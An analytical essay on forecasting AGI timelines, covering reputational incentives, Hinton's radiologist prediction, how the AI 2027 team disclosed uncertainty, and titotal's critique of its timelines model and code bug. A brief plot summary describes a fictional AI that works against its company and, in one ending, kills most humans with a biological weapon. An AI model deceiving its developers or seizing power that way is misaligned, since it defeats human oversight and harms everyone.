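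Collins and Mandel think people listen for a recommendation. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, but "a 20% chance" could be a tip to buy. On average, participants took "unlikely" to mean 48%, so they weren't simply reading it as a number smaller than 20%.

If the same holds for AI, a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027 will lose less credibility if it arrives than one who called it unlikely, but will also get less credit if it doesn't. Some people may even hear the 20% as a prediction that AGI is coming and count its absence as a miss, though the forecaster thought AGI was four times as likely not to arrive by then as to arrive.

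### Why caring about reputation can distort a forecast

Forecasters know that people will judge them, and may adjust what they say. Economists have modeled how this can push experts towards the consensus. Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040, and one expert has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 2030. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 2035.

Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040 and a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight and expects AGI in 2035. If she publishes that date, readers who assume she is honest can infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they will judge how well informed she was by how close her evidence came. Because she expects AGI in 2035, she wants them to think her evidence pointed there, so she forecasts 2037 or 2038, about halfway between 2035 and the consensus. Her published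 forecast is then closer to the consensus than the date she believes.

Readers may realise that experts do this and correct for it, which gives the experts a reason to move further. In the model, experts who face such readers can't credibly give an exact date, so they say something honest but imprecise, such as "before the consensus date". These experts are vague even though they want readers to judge them, unlike the writers Kent suspected of being vague to escape responsibility. A proper scoring rule like the Brier score removes the problem, because it rewards accurate forecasts, not the appearance of having had good evidence.

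Competing for credit can also push forecasters to disagree with the consensus. Ten forecasters might all believe there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and compete for one prize, such as fame, which is split among those who turn out to be right. If nine say "after 2030", the tenth can join them and have an 80% chance of a tenth of the prize, which is worth 8% of it on average. By saying "before 2030", the tenth has a 20% chance of the whole prize, which is worth 20%. Forecasters will keep switching until two of them are saying "before 2030", at which point each of the ten can expect 10% of the prize. The public will see two camps disagreeing, even though all ten forecasters believe the same thing.

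Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the forecaster. A senior official with a good reputation has more to lose by departing from the consensus, while an unknown blogger gains little by repeating it.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the pressure to agree with the consensus in a laboratory. Participants made reports to evaluators, who compared the reports with the truth and judged how well informed each reporter was. As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty, although their behaviour didn't match the theory in every respect. The date of AGI is much more uncertain than next year's inflation, so experts may have less reason to hide an unusual view about it.

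### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

A contest for fame also tends to reward the wrong people. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they are also more likely to be among the few who get an extreme event right.

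In a hypothetical group of 200 forecasters, 100 are careful and 100 are excitable, and every year they all predict whether the stock market will crash. When a crash is coming, 10 careful forecasters and 60 excitable ones predict it. In a normal year, 1 careful forecaster and 40 excitable ones predict a crash that doesn't happen. After a crash, journalists looking for people who saw it coming will find 70, 60 of them excitable. But if crashes happen one year in twenty, the excitable forecasters are wrong 40% of the time and the careful ones about 5%.

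These numbers are invented, but Denrell and Fang report the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*.

This result is consistent with the earlier comparison between two forecasters who gave an event 20% and 2%. The event's arrival strongly favoured the one who had said 20%, but in that example the reader knew nothing else about either person. Here the excitable forecasters were more likely to foresee the crash, but their other predictions included many false alarms. Readers should therefore check a forecaster's other predictions before trusting them because of one famous success. If AGI did arrive in 2027, the people who had named that year would become very influential, and some of them would have been right by luck.

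### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, made one of the best-known failed predictions about AI and jobs. In 2016 he said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

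AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. There was still a significant shortage in 2025, the ninth year, which makes even the ten-year version of the prediction hard to defend. Radiology also remained one of the best-paid medical specialties.

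But the number of radiologists doesn't directly test Hinton's forecast. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, while AI Forecast Ledger graded whether it had displaced them. Software could become better than people at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton made a similar defense in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

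That defence works better for the forecast than for the advice. Someone could have been sure that AI would soon read scans better than people and still doubted that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If hospitals trained too many, some could move to other work, but making up a shortage would take at least five years. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, giving numbers for the forecast and reasons for the advice. If Hinton had done this, he would have had to explain why hospitals should risk a shortage rather than a surplus.

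The missed prediction seems to have done Hinton little harm. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, three years after his shorter deadline, and newspapers around the world reported his warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The prize was for research, so it doesn't show that anyone still trusted his dates. People haven't forgotten the miss, though. AI Forecast Ledger was still grading the prediction ten years after he made it.

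Medical students had more to lose. An American doctor who began training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, just as Hinton's five years ran out, and would have had no trouble finding a job. Hinton corrected himself in 2025, too late to help any student who had taken his advice and chosen another field. The growing workforce suggests that hospitals mostly ignored him. If they had listened, patients would have waited longer for their scans.

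### The fear of a quiet 2028

Hinton's wrong prediction did no obvious harm to deep learning, which went on to attract far more money and talent than it had in 2016. Wrong predictions may do more harm to AI alignment research. One critic of *AI 2027* worried that in 2028, when everyone could see that the disasters predicted in 2025 had not come close to happening, the public might take alignment research no more seriously than people in 2013 took the prophecy that the world would end in 2012.

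Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, replied that this was a very reasonable concern. He said the team probably should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer when it published the scenario, or taken the time to move the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median had shifted to 2028. The team hoped to set future scenarios further ahead. He added that they had expected far fewer readers than they got, and had put much of their effort into attracting an audience and perhaps too little into considering what would follow if they succeeded.

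The critic doubted that more disclaimers would have helped, because a long document full of research and statistics looks confident even when it includes caveats about uncertainty. The experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest that readers might forgive a confident manner but not a confident claim that turns out false. The forecast has the year in its title, where every reader would see it, but many readers would miss its probabilities. Newspapers have already reported the group's later revisions as a retreat.

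Lifland also said that events in the scenario moved faster than in about 80% of the futures he thought possible, which implies a roughly 80% chance that AI would be behind the scenario's schedule at the end of 2027. He and his co-authors therefore had to accept that they would probably miss the date and face any backlash that followed. They could still think the scenario worth publishing if it led enough people to prepare for the 20% chance that AI would keep pace with it.

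It is hard to predict how far a backlash would spread, because the experiments measured what people thought of the adviser who was wrong, not of the adviser's colleagues. Hinton's case is only mildly reassuring, since deep learning had useful commercial products, while alignment researchers depend much more on officials and donors trusting their judgment. However, the comparison with 2012 is unfair in one respect, because the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous don't depend on 2027 in the way that the 2012 prophecy depended entirely on its date. Many of the people who make these arguments, including Yudkowsky and Soares, have refused to name a year.

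The events of 2026 have made a quiet 2028 less likely, at least for AI's abilities. The critic also predicted that by the end of 2027 people would broadly agree that language models were reaching a plateau, and that AI would still have produced no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. With a year to go, both predictions look badly wrong. In August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger rated a forecast of superhuman AI coders by 2027 as on track.

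However, the critic was worried about failed predictions of doom, and AI can become far more capable by 2028 without causing a catastrophe. Sceptics could then say that the alarmists had been right about the technology but wrong about the danger. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the AI doesn't wipe out humanity until 2030, so the story wouldn't be contradicted if there had been no catastrophe by January 2028. Few people who know only the title will realise this. The authors could make the misunderstanding less likely by publishing, before January 2028, a list of what they do and don't expect to have happened by then.

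## How did the authors of AI 2027 state their uncertainty?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* as a website in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The story covers 2025 and 2026 a few months at a time, then goes through 2027 month by month.

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI to speed up its own research. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. By April OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do all of the company's programming. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that the newest model seems to be working against the company, and a committee of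 executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain switches to a safer design that works, and humans stay in charge.

A panel beside the text shows statistics that change as the reader scrolls. For 2026, for example, it lists OpenBrain's annual revenue as $35 billion and AI's share of US power capacity as 2.5%.

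### Why the story is so specific

The AI Futures Project writes on the front page of AI 2027 that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so the team tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. The team also hoped that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" and encouraging critics to state their disagreements would make it possible to see years later who was right.

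The panel only partly serves that purpose. Anyone can check the $35 billion figure, but it has no range, so readers can't tell whether $20 billion would have surprised the authors. Some of the story's other details are too specific for any reader to mistake for confident predictions. When China steals the model, for instance, the thieves copy it in 100-gigabyte pieces from 25 separate servers. For claims between these extremes, it is hard to tell which ones the authors believed and which ones they needed for the plot.

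In August 2026, Lifland explained on episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, how the team chose what happens in AI 2027. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI would turn out misaligned and how far the government would get involved, the team tried to write what it thought most likely, then filled in details it knew were improbable. For example, the story has to give the AI some ultimate goals, and Lifland recalled giving the version they chose a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said that many of the authors had put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, as it does in the story, at close to 50%, and that his own figure was now lower.

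Choosing the most likely event at every step also makes a story too calm. Lifland imagined a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, although it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more such events, but each one would have given critics an improbable event to criticize.

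*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a similar criticism. It called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and argued that a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could slow AI more than any breakthrough could speed it up. According to the essay, readers would therefore probably look back on the story as too fast, and it would have been better if *AI 2027* had predicted this reaction more visibly.

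### A second ending and two boxes

Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings for several reasons. They wanted to work out what success might look like, and they found it very hard to write a realistic ending in which the world slowed down long enough to make AI reliably safe. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

The slowdown ending shows that the authors weren't sure AI would kill everyone. But it splits from the race ending only in the autumn of 2027, and superintelligence follows fairly soon in both, so readers can't learn from it how unsure the authors were of the date. A third ending, in which OpenBrain's AI got stuck and still needed years of work at the end of 2027, would have shown that uncertainty.

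AI 2027 addresses uncertainty about timing mainly in two expandable boxes. In the first, at the end of 2026, the authors say their forecast up to then is much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, AI has a large effect on the speed of AI research, which is harder to predict. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In the second box, in October 2027, they compare guessing the AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

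These are large admissions. But none of the authors had a median date for AGI as early as 2027, and readers could easily conclude that they did, because the first box also calls the year-long climb "roughly our median guess".

### The dates the authors believed

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland's was 2031, and he expected the superhuman coder in 2030, three years later than in the story. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said that he and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is consistent with Lifland's estimate of an 80% chance that AI would fall behind the story's schedule.

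AI 2027 took its year from the first draft, which Lifland wrote in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, the lead author. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median then, and it still was when the team finished a full draft in December 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of the research that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were doing for the scenario's timelines model.

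Kokotajlo considered setting the story a year later, but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and he thought it would not have changed the story's implications. Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and that it "would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but that moving AGI to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Kokotajlo has said they would have changed the date if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

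Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's, but they didn't affect the choice of year because the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view. Lifland preferred this to design by committee, and he was happy to help because he found 2027 plausible enough. He later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own.

### The dispute over the title

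The work of rewriting explains why 2027 stayed in the story, but the team could have changed the title in minutes. They held a survey to choose it. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 scenario, and his third choice was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with others had already convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He now thinks that only his third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*, and he used it as an unofficial subtitle when he announced the scenario on a forum. The web address proposed for that title, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

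One reader objected that if the authors' own median forecasts were right, the title *AI 2027* would discredit the warning just before people needed it. If AGI came in 2030, officials would have had two years to get used to dismissing the people who had warned them.

Yudkowsky also disliked the title. He thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain and hurt "more cooperative actors", presumably people like him who had avoided naming a year. He hadn't objected before publication because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had wanted his feedback and would probably have changed the title if he had asked.

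A more sympathetic reader told Kokotajlo not to worry about the title. The reader argued that if AI has made enough progress by the end of 2027 that nobody regards it as a normal technology, nobody will hold the title against him, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. The first claim seems right, but the second is less convincing. Someone with Lifland's beliefs could see an uneventful 2027 and still expect AGI in the early 2030s, and a later title would have usefully delayed that person's embarrassment by two years.

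In the comments under Ord's *Broad timelines*, one person asked why the AI 2027 team hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030. The commenter found it slightly disingenuous to pick the most likely year, and expected the public to conclude after 2027 that the "tech-bro idiots" were always wrong. Lifland answered that using the most likely year was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecaster's beliefs and the forecaster was transparent about using it.

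By Lifland's own figures, 2027 narrowly meets the numerical condition, since he gave about a 20% chance to events moving that fast. But the condition is loose, because when a forecaster thinks AGI could take decades, the 85th percentile may be so late that a scenario set in 2040 would also meet it. His defence therefore depends mostly on whether the authors were transparent.

Another commenter compared the scenario to a work plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months and still write down steps that add up to four, leaving two months for delays they can't foresee individually. The four-month list is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. The first commenter replied that a plan with no delays describes things going faster than expected. A manager would probably still want to see the list, but could reasonably object if its heading gave four months as the completion time.

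The same thread included the argument that people should hear about a serious risk even if it is less than 50% likely to happen that soon. Elsewhere, a reader guessed that the authors had wanted to draw attention to a chance of around 10% because most people put it far lower. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. Still, the argument for telling people about less likely risks is a good reason to write a story set in 2027, much as Ord's mayor should prepare for a volcano that probably won't erupt next year.

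The case for naming a year is weaker in a title, which has no room for a probability. One critic thought that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either impossible or certain, and a year on its own encourages them to treat it as certain. A later year would have reduced the risk of a false alarm but weakened the warning. To reduce that risk to one in five, the team would have had to name its 80th-percentile year, which could have been a decade or more away. A title without a year would have avoided the problem, though some readers doubted that it would have attracted as much attention.

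### What was easy to find, and what was in a footnote

The authors disclosed a good deal about their uncertainty, but they put it in very different places.

| What the authors disclosed | Where readers could find it |
|---|---|
| The story depicts one of many possible futures | Main text of the front page |
| The authors' medians were later than 2027 | First footnote on the front page; main text from November 2025 |
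| The forecast is much less certain after 2026 | Expandable box partway through the story |
| Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and other team members had later ones | Alexander's blog post |
| April 2027 is the last point that feels close to a robust prediction | "About" page, in a description of a role-playing exercise |

The general caveats were easy to find. In the second paragraph of the forum post that announced the scenario, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that the team was "highly uncertain, of course". But almost any forecast is uncertain, and readers couldn't tell from this caveat that the team expected AGI later than the title suggested. The front page described the scenario as the team's "best guess" and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", while their later medians were in a footnote. The main text, by contrast, included Lifland's first place on a forecasting leaderboard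 and Kokotajlo's record of successful predictions.

Kokotajlo explained the difference between his mode and his median elsewhere, including in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose at the time of the launch, and he was surprised that people later made so much of it. The authors weren't hiding their medians. But *Thoughts on AI 2027* described the caveat as "tucked away", which seems fair because someone could have read the whole story without opening the notes and missed it.

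The remark about April 2027 was even harder to find. It is on the "About" page, where the AI Futures Project explains that its role-playing exercise starts in that month because major governments might consider extreme moves afterwards. Superintelligence, the event that made the scenario famous, arrives later. If the same sentence had appeared at the end of the April chapter, readers would have known that the rest of the scenario went beyond what the team could predict with any confidence.

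Later in 2025 a reader urged Kokotajlo to rename the scenario "If AI was 2027", because many people would remember only the title. He thought renaming had serious drawbacks as a way to publicise something the team had said from the beginning, but conceded that they might have to. Instead, on 22 November, the authors added a paragraph to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 was their modal year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

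This put the most important caveat where everyone would see it, but more than seven months late. Almost a million people had visited the site in the first few weeks. The wording is also vague for a project meant to be quantitative. "Somewhat longer" covers both Kokotajlo's one extra year and Lifland's four, and giving the two medians would have taken no more space.

Lifland told AXRP that people had focused on the date more than the team expected, partly because of the title. He was glad that many readers had come to believe that AGI could arrive quickly, but some had fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed if it wasn't the authors' median. He was also disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario, including the alternative scenarios that people submitted. The title may be part of the reason, because it gave readers a date they could argue about without discussing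 the steps that the authors had spent more than a year working out.

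## Was it right to publish a date that rested on a weak model?

When *AI 2027* came out, its website carried a quantitative forecast that seemed to support the date. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning and that they hadn't transferred its results into the story, but readers who saw its graphs and simulations could easily have assumed that they had.

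### From task lengths to a date

The forecast relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gave AIs a range of software tasks and timed skilled people on the same ones. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes with an 80% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

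In the simpler of their two methods, "time horizon extension", Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder and how soon AI would reach it. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024, though the faster rate was based on only a few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. They disagreed much more about the horizon required. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, which is about 10 doublings from a starting horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's was 10 years, or about 16 doublings, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He set it so high partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and partly because the people METR timed were often new to the code.

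They then added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research. Since they were unsure of most of these numbers, they ran the calculation many times with values drawn from wide ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

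Lifland put more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would take to progress from there to month-long coding projects, and how long to close six remaining gaps, such as coping with huge codebases and working without ready-made tests. This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028.

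Those estimates were largely guesses about technology that didn't exist yet. Lifland's central figures for the six gaps add up to about 25 months, and Jurkovic's to about 17. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who also contributed to the forecast, gave figures that add up to 62. Schwarz writes in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that FutureSearch thought the other forecasts "excellently done". Although all three agreed on the method, their overall medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

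### A curve that reaches infinity

The shape of the trend matters even more than the gaps. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before ("superexponential" growth), and a 10% chance that growth would slow down.

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The second then takes 5.4, the third 4.86, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings take only

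6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after five years, however short it was at the start. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, this would happen after ten years, and with a constant doubling time it would never happen.

More generally, let *H*₀ be the starting horizon, *T* the length of the first doubling and *a* the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The horizon after time *t* is

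*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *at*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon goes to infinity as the bracket approaches zero, which happens at *t* = *T*/*a*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is 45 months after March 2025, or December 2028. The table gives the time needed to reach each forecaster's required horizon on these central figures, without counting any speedup from AI doing research.

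| Trend | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland required a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic did. This delays the superhuman coder by more than two years on the exponential trend, but by only eight months on the superexponential one. Anyone who accepts the superexponential trend has therefore more or less accepted a date before 2029, whatever they think a superhuman coder needs to be able to do.

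### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the forecast and its roughly 300 lines of code. Titotal mainly objected that the team had given so much weight to an unusual curve with so little justification. The team had also fixed the 10% figure, with no allowance for uncertainty, although it was one of the numbers in the model that most affected its results. Lifland later admitted to AXRP that the choice was crude and amounted to picking a number that seemed "roughly reasonable".

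One of the team's arguments for the curve was evidence against it. The team had noted that companies used to hold finished models back for longer, a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 compared with one month for Grok 3, and took this as a sign of accelerating progress. But if the older models were ready long before their release, the newer ones took longer to follow them than the release dates suggest. The team also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this, because AIs learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The recent acceleration in METR's data was real, but it could have been a one-off gain from a new kind of training.

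titotal cited a Reddit user who had changed the model's starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, to show how little it mattered. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, with Lifland's central figures, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by only eight months. Lifland partly answered this by saying that anyone who shortens the horizon that much should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, but the original model didn't make that adjustment.

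The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. With these speedups included, the superexponential curve didn't match METR's measurements of earlier models either.

The second method had a different problem. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026, but they didn't use it in their simulation. They entered their own ranges instead, and Lifland's extended to January 2031. Titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised because a table did list the ranges. He still thought readers would believe that the dates came from the data.

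Titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched closely, but in 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six possible futures without endorsing any. In the fastest, AI met both forecasters' requirements in mid-2026. On METR's plain exponential trend, it met Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. In the slowest, progress levelled off and AI never met either.

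### The graph that wasn't the forecast

A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a curve rising through METR's measurements to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo posted that a new AI's result was consistent with it, while warning that it was much too early to tell. But the model hadn't produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

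According to the published graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone would cut the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 30. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse. Lifland then plotted some of the simulations that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve didn't represent them.

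This was a serious mistake for a team that wanted people to check its predictions. Readers would have judged the model by whether new results fell on the curve, when those results were not evidence about the model either way.

### What the authors changed, and what they didn't

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days, thanked titotal and paid him $500 for finding mistakes. They paid the same amount to Peter Johnson, whose criticisms had led Lifland to revise the model in May. They apologised for the graph and withdrew the argument about release delays. In December 2025 they published a fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

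The largest change in May accounted for diminishing returns. Lifland had assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, progress would be twice as fast. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. According to Lifland, correcting this added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon method, and all the May changes together moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029.

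Titotal's backwards test led the authors to a bug in the model's code. The model gradually raised the speed of research from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times normal when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole number, giving √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, so the model greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing the bug added about nine months to the forecast.

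After all the corrections, Lifland's median in the time-horizon method was November 2029, more than two years later than the original, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that 30% was still substantial, so their conclusion that 2027 was a serious possibility still held. That's true, but such a modest conclusion would have held after almost any correction. The model put 45% weight on a curve that reaches infinity by the end of 2028 and used wide ranges for everything else, so it was never likely to rule out 2027.

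They kept the superexponential curve. They said they should have given it more than a 45% chance, and Lifland gives it about 90% in a newer model. They reason that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential trend can't reach infinity in a finite time. They also think long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a 100-year project needs to learn little more to manage a 500-year one.

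These are decent reasons to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but they don't establish when it will. AXRP's host asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that this was an unavoidable problem with current forecasts. The original curve also implies very strange progress. On its central figures, AI would go from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, and titotal asked what could possibly improve that much so quickly.

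After the bug fix, the superexponential curve fitted past data much better, but the exponential one fitted worse. The forecasters admitted that this was luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

### Should they have published it?

Titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he objected to "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research", attaching them to a short story, and promoting them on podcasts, because he had seen people base life decisions on the result. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to give his own forecast.

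The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. A student who goes to law school without thinking about AGI is in effect betting that it is far away. They thought "vibes+modeling" was better than the alternative, intuition alone. A model can also be fixed. They mentioned an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting a few key numbers moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Titotal's critique is good evidence for this argument, since nobody could have found a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months if Kokotajlo had relied on intuition alone.

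But the corrections came after the website's early surge of visitors, and probably few of those visitors read them. Most readers couldn't judge the code and wouldn't know the outcome for years, so they had little to go on but the forecast's apparent confidence. They were in much the same position as the participants in the advice experiments who never learned how accurate their adviser was.

Michelle Ma (2025), in *The practical value of flawed models*, accepted titotal's technical criticisms, and had set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when she tried the code. She still thought people were right to act on the forecast. She found people who had moved into AI safety work, saved more, saved less so they could donate, or postponed children, PhDs and buying a house. She considered these reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage, and thought far more people were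 making the opposite mistake of doing nothing. She argued that good models take time to build, and that if AGI is close, there may not be enough time to build one before acting.

Ma is right that inaction is also a bet, but some of her examples are less harmless than she suggests. Some people who put off having children for several years will find that they can't have them. And a forecast that leads some people to save more and others to save less isn't clear guidance. For decisions like these, it matters whether the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 55% or 30%.

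A commenter on Ma's essay, who had spent more than a decade in technology forecasting, put *AI 2027* and its supporting documents in the top 1% of such reports, including some that investors buy for $5,000. The high ranking may partly reflect the weakness of the other reports. The commenter also warned that people who believe such reports' conclusions "tend to have a bad time", and said the reports are valuable because they let readers explore different assumptions. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, was grateful for titotal's critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

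A clearer label could have answered most of titotal's complaint about polish. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer near the top of the *Timelines Forecast*, saying it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one because he feared that some readers would dismiss the forecast as useless. Some probably would have, but readers needed the disclaimer in April, when they were deciding how much to trust the forecast. The team was right to publish the model and its code, but it should not have let people think that the data had produced the date.

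By August 2026 Lifland's view of the critique hadn't changed much. He told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led to changes in the model, but that he disagreed with basically all of the arguments against the value of this kind of work. He hoped forecasters would find a trend that most of them could agree on how to extend. METR's trend came closer than anything before it, he said, but by then AIs had become so good at METR's tasks that the tests could barely measure further progress.

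## How close have dated AI scenarios come to what happened?

A scenario is harder to grade than a single forecast. The Brier score needs a probability for every claim, and scenarios seldom give one. Graders have to decide which sentences count as claims, what would make each one true, and how much credit to give for an event that happens two years early. They have made these choices differently for Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*.

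### Thirty-five claims from 2021

In 2025 a reader of *What 2026 looks like* took 35 claims from its chapters for 2022 to 2024 and scored them. A claim got two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
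| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row adds up the yearly figures. The evaluator's total line has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which leaves out two claims. The published average of 1.43 points is also slightly higher than the 1.34 that the yearly figures give. The evaluator changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, so some of the figures may come from an earlier version. Whichever figures are used, Kokotajlo got more than half the claims right and a fifth or slightly less wrong.

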